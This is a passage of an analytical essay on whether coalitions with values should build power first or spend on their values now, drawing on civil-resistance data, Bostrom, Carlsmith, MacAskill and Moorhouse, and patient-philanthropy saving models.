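Open generosity might win friends for a group that could make enemies by seeking power. Alexander's main example is the early Christians, who seem to have won by being good to everyone. In computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, programs that always cooperate do badly because others exploit them, while programs that return good for good and harm for harm do well. According to Alexander, the early Christians nonetheless came close to cooperating with everybody. They gave charity to pagans as well as to one another, and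 nursed pagans through plagues at serious risk to themselves. The apostle Paul told them it was better to be cheated than to take a fellow Christian to a pagan court. Many martyrs prayed for the Romans who were killing them. Julian, an emperor hostile to Christianity, complained that Christians supported "not only their poor, but ours as well".

The early Christians' success is harder to explain because they did not help only each other. Christianity did better than the mystery cults, secret religious societies whose members also helped one another. Both would have given people in a corrupt empire a practical reason to join, since their members did not cheat them, so this attraction alone does not explain why Christianity did better.

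Alexander suggests nine explanations, which he calls weak, for how the church grew while practicing unlimited kindness. Kindness to strangers may have been good publicity. A command to love one's enemies may have attracted people who wanted to do something heroic, and unlimited kindness may be more satisfying and easier to keep up than kindness with conditions. Such demands may have put off everyone except the very scrupulous, so the movement started with unusually trustworthy members. Cynics who assume that every movement exaggerates may still have expected some help from one that claimed to love all mankind. The church avoided the trouble of keeping free riders out by accepting them, and perhaps most people do not take advantage of a group that welcomes them. People may be so bad at predicting consequences that clever exceptions to kindness usually backfire. Finally, kindness may have done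 nothing for the church's growth and been a side effect of an intense love of God.

If that is right, a coalition that copied the charity without the faith would have the expense without the growth. Alexander gives no figures on how fast the church grew or why converts joined, so it is hard to choose between the nine. The timing of his best witness is also a problem. Julian ruled in the early 360s, about half a century after the emperor Constantine began to favour the church, so Christians had by then long had imperial support as well as a reputation for kindness.

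Alexander does not fully recommend the strategy. When people in his own movements argue about whether to protect their public image, he usually sides with the pragmatists. He has seen enough public relations disasters to doubt that people forgive the ones caused by moral purity.

He was drawn to the early Christians because they won. He also mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that may have followed similar principles, but their enemies killed so many of them that he can't be sure. A small sect that its neighbours destroyed in its first year might leave no record. Historians can study the generous movements that survived, but they can't tell how much generosity improves a movement's chances without knowing how many others perished.

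### What the record of civil resistance adds

Political scientists have tried to deal with this problem by counting failures as well as successes. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. They gathered the nonviolent campaigns from earlier research and asked experts which ones were missing. They took most of the violent campaigns from a database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

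Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolence works because it wins allies. More people are willing to join a boycott or a strike than an armed group. When a government shoots unarmed protesters, it may lose the support of its own public and of foreign states. Soldiers and officials can also change sides more safely if the opposition is not trying to kill them.

The data support only part of this explanation. When governments responded with violence, the odds of full success rather than failure were more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success, but nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether such defections happened. Violent crackdowns also did not make nonviolent campaigns significantly more likely to succeed, which they should have done if repression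 regularly backfired.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. The gap between the two methods remained, but both had become much less successful.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

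Governments may have learned how to divide protest movements and provoke them into violence. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements, which have come to rely too much on street demonstrations and have shrunk. The average nonviolent campaign at its peak involved 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Movements that demand democracy have done even worse. Governments have defeated about 90% of them since 2010, according to the Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard.

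Nonviolent campaigns are also less likely to face mass killings. Peace Science Digest, summarising Chenoweth's research, reports mass killings in 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones between 1955 and 2013. But 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006.

The comparison's main weakness is that it leaves out early failures. Stephan and Chenoweth could not include nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed soon after they began, which they call the major limitation of their study. The 51% success rate would fall to 26% if they had missed almost one failed nonviolent campaign for every nonviolent campaign they recorded. That is a lot, but nobody knows how many protest movements ended with the arrest of their first dozen members. Some failed violent campaigns are missing too, because the civil war database excludes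 rebellions that the army puts down before 1,000 people have died in battle.

Fewer missing cases may be enough to overturn statistical results that take other causes into account. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reproduced the original findings, then used simulations to test how overlooked campaigns would affect them, and found them highly sensitive to such omissions. The title compares studying the campaigns that are easiest to find to searching only where the light is good.

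Deciding which campaigns were nonviolent is also hard, because unarmed crowds sometimes riot or fight back when the police attack. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, argues that earlier researchers handled such cases badly. When he added nineteenth-century campaigns and others they had left out, the success rate for nonviolence was 48%. This is only slightly below the original figure, so his objection to how researchers classify campaigns is stronger.

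In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) claim that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence. They also find that modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models weaken the findings, and conclude that comparisons between countries give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective. In August 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan produced a working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong", listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page. The simple success rates favour nonviolence, but it is still unclear how much of the difference nonviolence caused.

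Even if nonviolence caused the entire difference in success rates, this would support nonviolence as a method more than direct pursuit of one's values as a whole. Stephan and Chenoweth note that the vast majority of participants in nonviolent struggles had no principled commitment to nonviolence. Many may have thought that strikes and boycotts would work. A power-first coalition could adopt the same methods for the same reason, and drop them when they stopped working. The findings do count against the assumption that a group must become as violent as its opponent to win.

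Winning allies also requires an audience willing to sympathise, and the political scientists Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found that this willingness depends on who is protesting. In their research, according to Inkstick's *The Limits of Non-Violence, Part I*, nonviolent movements drawn from a country's dominant ethnic group were roughly 20% more likely to succeed than violent ones, but movements of ethnic minorities had no such advantage. A persecuted minority may therefore win far fewer allies than a larger group that behaves just as well.

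Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and business owners, who may change sides even if the dictator never would. Good conduct can work against such a defector by winning these people over. It would do nothing against a fleet of Locust probes, which have no crews to persuade.

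## The case for restraining competition instead of winning it

A coalition that can't outgrow a rival or win over the rival's supporters may still be able to change what the rival gains by competing. In a well-policed town, a shopkeeper can't take over the street by burning down his neighbours' shops, so the neighbours don't need to be capable of arson to stay in business. Some writers want similar limits on much larger contests, so that neither ruthlessness nor endless accumulation gives an advantage.

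### How agents who enjoy life could disappear

Bostrom made an early case for limiting competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described two ways evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent systems while eliminating everything people care about. He was arguing against the comforting belief that evolution leads to ever higher and more worthwhile forms of life.

In one scenario, people have become software and can replace parts of their own minds. Some hand over their arithmetic or bargaining to specialised programs that do it better. Whoever hands over the most does best and makes the most copies of themselves. Eventually nothing conscious may be left, although the economy keeps growing. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but only work, because those who spent resources on friendship, music or play have lost out to those who didn't.

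Bostrom called agents who devote resources to such things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He suggested that they have survived so far partly because their pleasures have competitive uses. Being funny or dancing well is hard to fake, so it shows potential mates and allies that a person is clever or healthy. But advanced minds may find more efficient ways to prove their quality, and would then have no competitive reason to joke or dance.

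His remedy was to change the "fitness function", meaning the conditions that decide which agents multiply. A tax could do this for the saver and the spender in the earlier example. Suppose a government taxes every group's income at 50% but lets each group deduct its spending on schools and clinics from its tax bill. The saver pays the full tax and reinvests the rest. The spender, who puts half its income into schools and clinics, owes nothing and reinvests the same amount as the saver. After 50 years each owns 344 units, so the spender has half of their combined wealth instead of the 23% it would have had without the tax. If the spender put only a tenth of its income into clinics, a 10% tax would be enough.

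The tax fails if the saver can move to a country that doesn't levy it. The saver would grow at the full rate there, and a government that wanted to keep its savers would have to cut the tax. Bostrom therefore thought that, under some conditions, only a "singleton" could prevent the loss of eudaemonic agents. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a world dictatorship. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could solve coordination problems that a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve.

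Bostrom's argument requires valued activities to slow down the agents who pursue them for as long as competition lasts. This fits firms and states better than it fits Shulman's Eudaimonians, because the members of firms and states can't put off friendship and music until the competition is over.

### Preventing rivals that nobody can bargain with

Agreements can end races that everyone regrets, but they can't stop locusts. Carlsmith concluded that somebody has to prevent locusts from ever existing or from growing strong enough to matter. He mentioned bans on creating them, and compulsory limits on space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, technology and military build-up.

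Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. But he notes that a society may need similar controls anyway, to stop people from creating beings that want others to suffer or from spreading instructions for technologies that could destroy everything. If so, restraining locusts may require little power beyond what some authority would already have. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of prevention and restraint, at least of locust-like values, despite the dangers.

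A majority has an advantage because, as Christiano noted, it can stop a minority instead of copying its strategy. Suppose it takes ten units of resources to disable one unit of a determined rival's. A coalition with 99 units can disable a rival with one unit and have 89 left, but a coalition with 10 units would need 900 to disable a rival with 90.

The longer the majority waits, the more resources it needs to restrain a rival. If the rival grows by 5% a year, and the majority grows by 2.5% because it spends half its income, the rival will be a tenth of the majority's size after about 95 years. Disabling it would then use up everything the majority owned. Restraining a rival takes the fewest resources when it is small, but that is also when others have seen the least of its behaviour.

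### Bargains between value systems

Most rivals want something a coalition could give them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, since most of their owners would rather have his money. People can trade for moral reasons too. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering.

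In their largest example, a majority want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a minority of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach. If there were a billion other galaxies, the utilitarians would give up only about a billionth of what they wanted. Neither group has to defeat the other, and the utilitarians might get this deal even if they were very few.

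Groups can also trade across time. A coalition that wants clinics this year could trade part of its claim on the distant future to a patient rival. It would still lose long-run influence, but it would have agreed to the loss. Bargaining early may help groups with unusual aims, because most people today would be happy with goods that they soon have enough of, so they should be easy to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once people are very rich, they will care more about things they never tire of and be much harder to satisfy.

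The same resources can sometimes serve different aims. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings that have both. Such compromises become unlikely when each side wants to fill the universe with something very specific and values every extra galaxy as much as the last. Two sects with different gods may agree that worship is important but still have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is an altruist when the bargaining happens, altruists might make up one in a hundred of the people who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. If the people in this group have little to trade with each other, the altruists keep roughly the share they started with.

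Threats can make bargaining dangerous for anyone with scruples. Suppose Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob pays her. If he pays, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Even a few threats could do great harm if bad things take fewer resources to produce than good ones. If people spent 1% of resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things, and each unit spent on threats did 50 times as much harm as another unit did good, the harm would cancel about half the good. If it did 100 times as much harm, the harm would slightly outweigh the good.

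People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should try hard to prevent threats, even if they have to sacrifice something to do so, but they are not sure that a legal system able to prevent them would be stable or acceptable to everyone. Bargaining therefore doesn't remove the need for restraint, because somebody still has to protect people from extortion.

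MacAskill and Moorhouse still argue that individuals shouldn't respond by seeking power for themselves. They imagine someone with a billionth of all power, in a world where people's values never converge, however long they reflect. Increasing her power a hundredfold would raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. If people's values would converge under good conditions, she could probably do more by slightly improving everyone's chances of reaching those conditions. The argument is weaker for a large state or alliance, which might gain a sizeable share of all power.

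### What restraint could cost

An authority strong enough to hold back every dangerous rival could also oppress everyone else. Carlsmith warned that people who want more control tend to picture the version they like best, but may get a totalitarian or incompetent one. He sees danger in both too much control and too little, and admitted that wanting the right mix is "kind of boring". When an audience member compared his conclusion to liberal democracy, which puts targeted limits on competition under capitalism, he said his view was not far from that.

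Liberal democracies break up monopolies and ban private armies without becoming tyrannies, which is some evidence that limited restraint can work. But their governments also face foreign rivals and citizens who might leave. A singleton would have no foreign rivals on Earth, and its critics would have no other country to move to.

Restraint can also wrong people who don't exist yet. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that every new power over nature gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. He thought this could end with a few hundred "conditioners" deciding what billions of later people would value. In an essay on the book, Carlsmith finds its philosophy often sloppy but takes this worry seriously. He points out that even a democratic process including everyone alive would involve very few people compared with the number whose values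 it influenced.

Lewis objected to people who shape others for their own purposes, as a poultry-keeper does with birds. He had no objection to teachers who pass on standards they must also obey, and compared them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. By that test, a law against conquest that also binds the government is much easier to defend than a law about what future people may want.

A world without dangerous competition might also stop improving. Guilds and monopolies keep newcomers out while their own work gets worse, and Carlsmith fears the same thing on a larger scale, where exploration, experiment and learning end. He thinks the fear of a single stagnant world culture is legitimate. He wants society to keep reflecting and changing without letting harmful competition back in, but he is unsure whether this is possible. Selection happens at many levels, and those who come to want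 growth for its own sake may have an advantage at each of them, so a government would have to watch for this in its own ministries as well as among its rivals.

Whoever restrains competitors will sometimes pick the wrong targets. Suppose one group in a hundred is an unconditional defector, and inspectors identify 90% of defectors but wrongly accuse 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 groups, they would catch 90 of the 100 defectors and accuse 495 harmless groups, so about 85% of the groups they restrained would be harmless.

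Carlsmith came to regret the word "locusts" because it makes rivals sound like pests, and suggested "power maximiser" instead. He ended his talk with "Witchgrass", a poem by Louise Glück in which a weed tells a gardener that it is not the enemy. An audience member pointed out that real rivals would be only partly like locusts, and Carlsmith replied that the same case for restraint would apply to any shift in that direction. But many companies, churches and states value growth partly for its own sake, and no obvious line separates them from locusts.

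A coalition can avoid some of these mistakes by restricting what groups do, regardless of what they want. The tax on the saver does this, as would a ban on burning galaxies. The ban would hold back locusts with little harm to anyone who wanted the galaxies for something else.

### Whether unrestrained competition would be so bad

The risks of restraint are worth taking only if the alternative is bad enough. Carlsmith thinks a locust world may be less bleak than people usually picture it. Locusts would have to build spacecraft to cross space, and keep learning to keep up with intelligent competitors. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. Competition might reward cooperation, but he doubts it would reward kindness to the weak. It might also produce a changing variety of life,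 like an ecosystem, instead of endless copies of one design. He suggests that people might see such a future much as they see nature now, with good and bad sides.

Another member of Carlsmith's audience thought that competition often rewards goodness, because firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve those who can pay, so if the agents who care about conscious life have no money, firms have no reason to supply what they value.

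MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that almost any goal requires knowledge and engineering, so a future in which nobody aimed at the good might still contain some good things, but they doubt it would contain enough. Someone who buys books because being well read is useful will probably own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge discussed how human values might survive among many competing AI systems in a December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). A LessWrong commenter read parts of the talk as suggesting that competition might ultimately favour love, play, curiosity and liberalism. The commenter disagreed, partly because AI systems could merge or make copies of themselves.

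The commenter's example was the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who associated art and science with the goal of compressing sensory data as much as possible. A machine could meet that goal far better by encrypting a long string of zeros, so that it looked random, and then revealing the key, which would let the data compress to almost nothing. Someone who expects competition to favour love may likewise have stopped looking before finding a less appealing strategy that works better.

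Carlsmith leaves the question open, but he thinks it is plausible that unlimited competition would be terrible, and that this is reason enough for people not to simply let it happen.

### The power that restraint requires

Somebody has to enforce limits on competition, so a coalition that wants limits must first have some power. This partly supports building power first, but the coalition may need less power to restrain its rivals than to win. It needs only enough to stop violations, whereas winning would require it to keep growing for as long as its rivals do. It can also recruit any group that would prefer a smaller contest.

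How much power the coalition needs depends on the rival. As in the earlier weapons treaty, a group that arms only to get ahead can be deterred with a smaller penalty than one that likes weapons for their own sake. If the rival will defect no matter what, the coalition needs enough force to disarm it.

If territory is easy to defend, restraining competition may not be worth the risk. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that territory in space is easy to defend at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. On those figures, a plan that stopped the locusts completely would do more harm than good if its chance of ending in a worthless tyranny were above 20%.

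A majority that acts together can enforce limits with the least effort, and one ruler can less easily misuse power that many groups share. But majorities also ban things they merely don't value. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalised although from a hedonist's point of view they are arguably the best goods money can buy. A small ruling group might permit what a majority would ban, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right moral views.

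Limiting the coalition's power to restraint would be difficult. A fleet that can stop locusts from burning galaxies can also stop anyone else from settling them. The coalition could require several members to agree before anyone used the fleet, but a rival could then block its use by bribing or frightening one of them.

The coalition could also limit the size of its own forces, but this would leave it weaker against outsiders who hadn't limited theirs. Someone asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained its own competition met aliens that had not. He agreed that it would lose or end up in a wasteful arms race, but guessed that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach. Governments that restrain competition among their own citizens can't assume they are alone, because they know they have neighbours.

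## What it costs to postpone one's values

A coalition with neighbours it can't restrain has to decide every year how much of its income to spend on its values and how much to reinvest. If it spends too much it becomes weak, and if it spends too little, people go without help they could have had. Simple models of saving can give rough estimates of the harm from either mistake.

### How fast a spender falls behind

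One group in the earlier table starts with 100 units, as its rival does, and spends a tenth of its 5% return on its values. Its wealth grows by 4.5% a year, while the rival reinvests everything and grows by 5%. After t years, the spender's share of their combined wealth is

share = 1.045^t / (1.045^t + 1.05^t)

The spender's share of the two agents' combined wealth falls from 50% to 38% after 100 years, 8% after 500 years and 0.8% after 1,000 years. The spender still gets richer. After a century it owns 8,159 units and has spent 895 on its values, while the saver owns 13,150 and has spent nothing.

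The falling share matters only if the rival might use its wealth against the spender. Suppose a coalition is safe as long as it is at least half as rich as its rival. It could spend a tenth of its returns for about 145 years before reaching that limit, half for 29 years, or all of them for 14. After that, it would have to save as much as the rival does to stay safe. A coalition that expects the danger to pass within a century could therefore spend a tenth of its returns throughout.

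### A contest with an end date

Now suppose the contest ends at a known date T, after which the coalition's wealth is useless to it. The coalition can spend its income but not its capital, which might be land or factories. Each unit it spends does the same amount of good at any date.

A unit of income spent at time t adds one unit to the total. If the coalition reinvests that unit at a growth rate g and spends the earnings every year until the end, it adds g × (T − t) units instead. Reinvesting is better when

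g × (T − t) > 1, or T − t > 1/g

When more than 1/g years remain, reinvesting the earnings for a while would increase the gain further. Once fewer than 1/g years remain, a reinvested unit can't earn back its own value in time. The best plan is therefore to reinvest everything until 1/g years before the end (20 years at 5% growth) and then spend all income.

The table shows what happens to 100 units over a century, depending on the year the coalition switches from reinvesting all its income to spending all of it.

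| Year of the switch | Wealth at the switch | Total spent by year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 |
| 40 | 704 | 2,112 |
| 60 | 1,868 | 3,736 |
| 80 | 4,956 | 4,956 |
| 90 | 8,073 | 4,037 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0 |

Switching 20 years too early loses a quarter of the possible spending, but switching 20 years too late loses all of it. A coalition that is unsure when to switch should therefore lean towards switching early.

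When a coalition should stop reinvesting depends on how many years remain, not on how rich it has become. At 2% growth it should stop 50 years before the end of the contest, and at 10% only ten years before. If the contest will last less than 20 years and growth is 5%, the coalition has no reason to reinvest at all. If it could sell its capital and spend the proceeds, the best choice in the model would be to wait until the last day, but spending a century's savings that quickly would waste most of them.

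The last 20 years, when the coalition spends all its income, are dangerous if it has an equally rich rival that keeps reinvesting. The coalition's share of their combined wealth would fall from 50% to 27%. The plan works only if the rival has stopped being a threat by then, or if the coalition can protect what it has with a much smaller share.

### The chance of never getting to spend it

The coalition might also lose its power, or the will to use it as planned, before the end. Let h be the chance of this each year. It covers defeat and confiscation as well as successors who no longer want clinics. If the coalition waits a year, it has 1 + g units for every unit it started with, but only a 1 − h chance of using them. On average, waiting pays only if

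(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1

At 5% growth and a 3% risk, the left side is 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185, so the coalition should wait. At a 6% risk, it is 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987, so the coalition should spend now. The break-even risk is about 4.8%. Over 50 years, 100 units grow to 1,147, but the coalition gets to spend an average of only 250 at a 3% risk and 52 at 6%.

The 250 is an average of a 22% chance of having 1,147 units and a 78% chance of having nothing. A coalition that wanted to be fairly sure of building some clinics would spend the 100 units now. In a contest with an end date, a coalition facing a 3% yearly risk should start spending about 31 years before the end instead of 20, because it may not be there to collect the later income.

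Waiting may also lose value because good deeds become more expensive. The saver in the earlier example could fund eleven clinics after 50 years instead of one now. If building costs rise by 3% a year, the saver can fund only 2.6. Adding a 3% yearly risk of losing the money cuts the average to 0.6, so even these modest rates make waiting worse than funding one clinic now.

Similar worries come up in the debate about "patient philanthropy", which means investing charitable money for decades or centuries before giving it away. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview with an economist, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, mentions that humanity might destroy itself before a trust spends its money, or that future people might be so rich that a gift does little for them. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) allows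 the cost of doing good, the interest rate and the discount rate all to change over time.

For some aims, nobody knows how costs will change. Someone planning to build a clinic can at least look up what clinics cost 50 years ago, but *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* notes that there is no simple model or empirical finding about how the cost of reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) changes from year to year.

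### Why some spending should start now

In the models so far, every unit of spending does the same amount of good, which is why the best choice is to spend either nothing or everything. But the first clinic in a town usually does more good than the tenth. If the coalition expects to be much richer later, it will have built the most useful clinics by then, so an extra unit of spending will do less good than it would today.

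Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the standard formula for someone spending alone from a fund that never has to end:

share of the fund to spend each year = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the rate of return and δ is time preference, the rate at which the spender discounts benefits just because they come later. The number γ measures how quickly returns diminish. If γ is 1, doubling the spending halves the value of the next unit, and if γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. With a 5% return, the formula gives these answers:

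| How fast returns diminish | No time preference | 2% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 0.5) | no best plan | no best plan | 5% |
| Moderately (γ = 1) | no best plan | 2% | 5% |
| Quickly (γ = 2) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Very quickly (γ = 3) | 3.3% | 4% | 5% |

In the cells without a best plan, a lower rate of spending is always better than a higher one, as long as it is above zero. The spender can therefore always do better by postponing a little more, but if it never spends, it gets nothing, which is the worst outcome.

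Impatience raises spending. But the bottom two rows show that someone who cares about people in a thousand years as much as people today may still have reason to start spending at once. If returns to spending diminish quickly, such a person should spend half the fund's yearly return from the beginning and let the fund grow by 2.5% a year. A power-first coalition therefore can't justify spending nothing just by saying that future lives count equally.

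The formula leaves out rivals. A fund that grows by 2.5% a year shrinks relative to one that grows by 5%, so a coalition in danger may have to spend less than the amount the formula gives.

### When others will pay for the present

A coalition is rarely the only source of money for the things it values. Governments and other charities fund clinics too, and some of them care much more about results this year. Trammell modelled two funders who support the same public good, such as medical research, which benefits both of them whoever pays for it. They have fixed budgets, earn the same risk-free return, and can see what the other spends. They differ only in how patient they are.

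In the simplest equilibrium, where neither funder would want to change their plan alone, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, and the patient funder spends nothing until the other's money runs out. This happens even if one is only slightly more patient than the other.

A patient funder may wait decades before it starts spending. Suppose investments return 5% a year, γ is 2, the patient funder has no time preference, and an impatient funder has a time preference of 5% a year. Under Trammell's formulas, the patient funder starts spending after about 17 years if the two have equal budgets, after 51 years if it begins with a tenth of the combined money, and after 98 years if it begins with a hundredth.

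The impatient funder gains from this arrangement. On its own, with a budget of 100 units, it would spend 5 units a year forever. Because it knows a patient funder with an equal budget will take over, it spends 8.75 units a year and leaves the later years to that funder. Spending drops to 5.8 units a year when the patient funder starts. The patient funder would have preferred to keep more money for later, but the impatient funder has already spent it.

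Trammell proves that any feasible outcome the two both prefer to the lopsided pattern can also be an equilibrium. For instance, they might agree to share the early spending, and each could threaten to return to the lopsided pattern if the other breaks the deal.

He also applied the model to laws that make charities spend, such as the American rule that foundations pay out at least 5% of their assets every year. If a patient funder has only a very small share of its field's money, such a rule can be almost as bad for it as losing its whole budget, at least in the version of the model where each funder leaves as much of the spending as it can to the other. Its money would do the most good long after everyone else had run out, and the rule makes it spend much of that money while others are still spending theirs.

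People with similar aims differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good. Of the 377 who answered a question on time preference, 44% reported none and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more. A coalition could therefore let its impatient members run the clinics while its patient members build up a fund. But Trammell also points to older economic models in which the most patient people eventually own everything, because they consume less and invest more. The coalition's most patient members might likewise end up controlling it.

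His result gives a coalition a reason to wait only if someone else is spending resources on what the coalition wants now, and a locust spends nothing on what the coalition values.

Yarrow Bouchard objects to patient philanthropy on different grounds in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025). Bouchard imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it in a global share index and earn 7% a year. After a century it would be worth about $8.7 trillion, as much as if the donor had invested it. Recipients who want more money later can therefore invest it themselves, and a donor who waits overrules those who would rather spend it now, for example on repairing a roof. But today's recipients can't speak for people born in 2100, who would probably prefer that the donor wait.

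### Delay on a cosmic scale

If people could eventually settle other stars, delay seems at first to lose an enormous number of potential lives. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could live as software on computers powered by those stars, each second of delay would lose about 10^29.

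Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about safety than speed, even though these figures seem to call for settling space as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of that time, and a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction would lose 1% of the expected value. Bostrom therefore put a one-point reduction in existential risk above avoiding 10 million years of delay. He used his title for the loss from settling space late, but many writers now use it for the loss from never settling space, as the reference page *Astronomical waste* explains.

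Cosmologists can estimate part of what is lost by waiting, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light sent from Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Each year, about three of them become unreachable, and the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion.

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
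|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but about 55 galaxies |

The percentages are about the same for spacecraft that average between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Ord concluded that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or what people did in each galaxy they reached, by one part in 5 billion.

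Other estimates of the boundary are close to his. Astronomers express it as a redshift, which measures how much the universe's expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put it at about 1.8, while *A Map of the Universe* gives 1.69. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of a small patch of sky, are already beyond it.

All these estimates assume that the expansion will keep accelerating. *Mapping the Cosmological Expansion* (2008) warns that this is not certain. The dark energy that drives the acceleration might fade, and more galaxies might then stay within reach, so waiting would mean losing even fewer of them. The universe might also collapse one day, which would end every civilisation in it.

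Christiano made a similar point about timing when he proposed the strategy-stealing assumption. He noted that people's decisions can speed up or delay space settlement by only a few decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. He thought those decisions would affect the long run mainly by changing whose preferences have influence, or by causing extinction.

In the first saving model, a group that spends a tenth of its returns for a century ends up about ten years behind where it would otherwise have been. If it has no rival, it loses about two billionths of the reachable galaxies to this delay. If it has a rival that starts equally rich and saves everything, its share of their combined wealth falls by 12 percentage points. If they later divide the galaxies in proportion to wealth, it loses 12% of all the galaxies. Almost all of the long-run loss from spending early therefore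 comes from the rival rather than the delay itself.

The risk of losing power or purpose is also far larger than the loss of galaxies. Even a risk of one in 10,000 a year is 500,000 times the yearly loss Ord calculated. To have a 90% chance of keeping both power and purpose through a billion-year wait, such as the one in Shulman's plan, a civilisation would need a yearly risk of about one in 10 billion, and it would be hard to build an institution that stable.

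The question remains open for people who mainly value the present. A delay of 50 years loses one hundred-millionth of the reachable galaxies, but it would last the rest of many living people's lives. Bostrom's argument for safety over speed assumes that losing a possible future life is as bad as other losses of value, and that its timing matters little or not at all.

He accepted that a "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, leads to a different conclusion. If nobody alive today will ever benefit from space colonization, extinction would cost each of them about 40 years of life on average. That would be a terrible loss, but its scale would be similar to the losses from poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority over everything else. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit,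 they need the technology before they die of old age, so speed matters as well as safety.

### How to know when to switch

A power-first coalition needs a way to tell when it has enough power. The models contain several possible signals, but most are hard for a coalition to read while it is still competing.

The 20-year rule requires an end date, but few contests have one that is known in advance. A mayor knows when her term ends, for example, but a state in an arms race has to guess when the race will end, and its best guess will depend on what its rivals tell it.

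Another signal to stop waiting is that growth has fallen below the yearly risk of losing power or purpose. This must happen eventually, because nothing can grow by 5% a year forever. A thousand years of 5% growth would multiply a fortune by more than 10^21. Expansion through space is slower still. If a civilisation spreads in every direction at a steady speed, its territory is proportional to the cube of the time since it set out, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t. This is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a millennium and 0.0003% after a million years. If its yearly risk is 0.1%, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 3,000 years. Hanson suggested that settlements far behind the frontier could switch to pursuing their values earlier.

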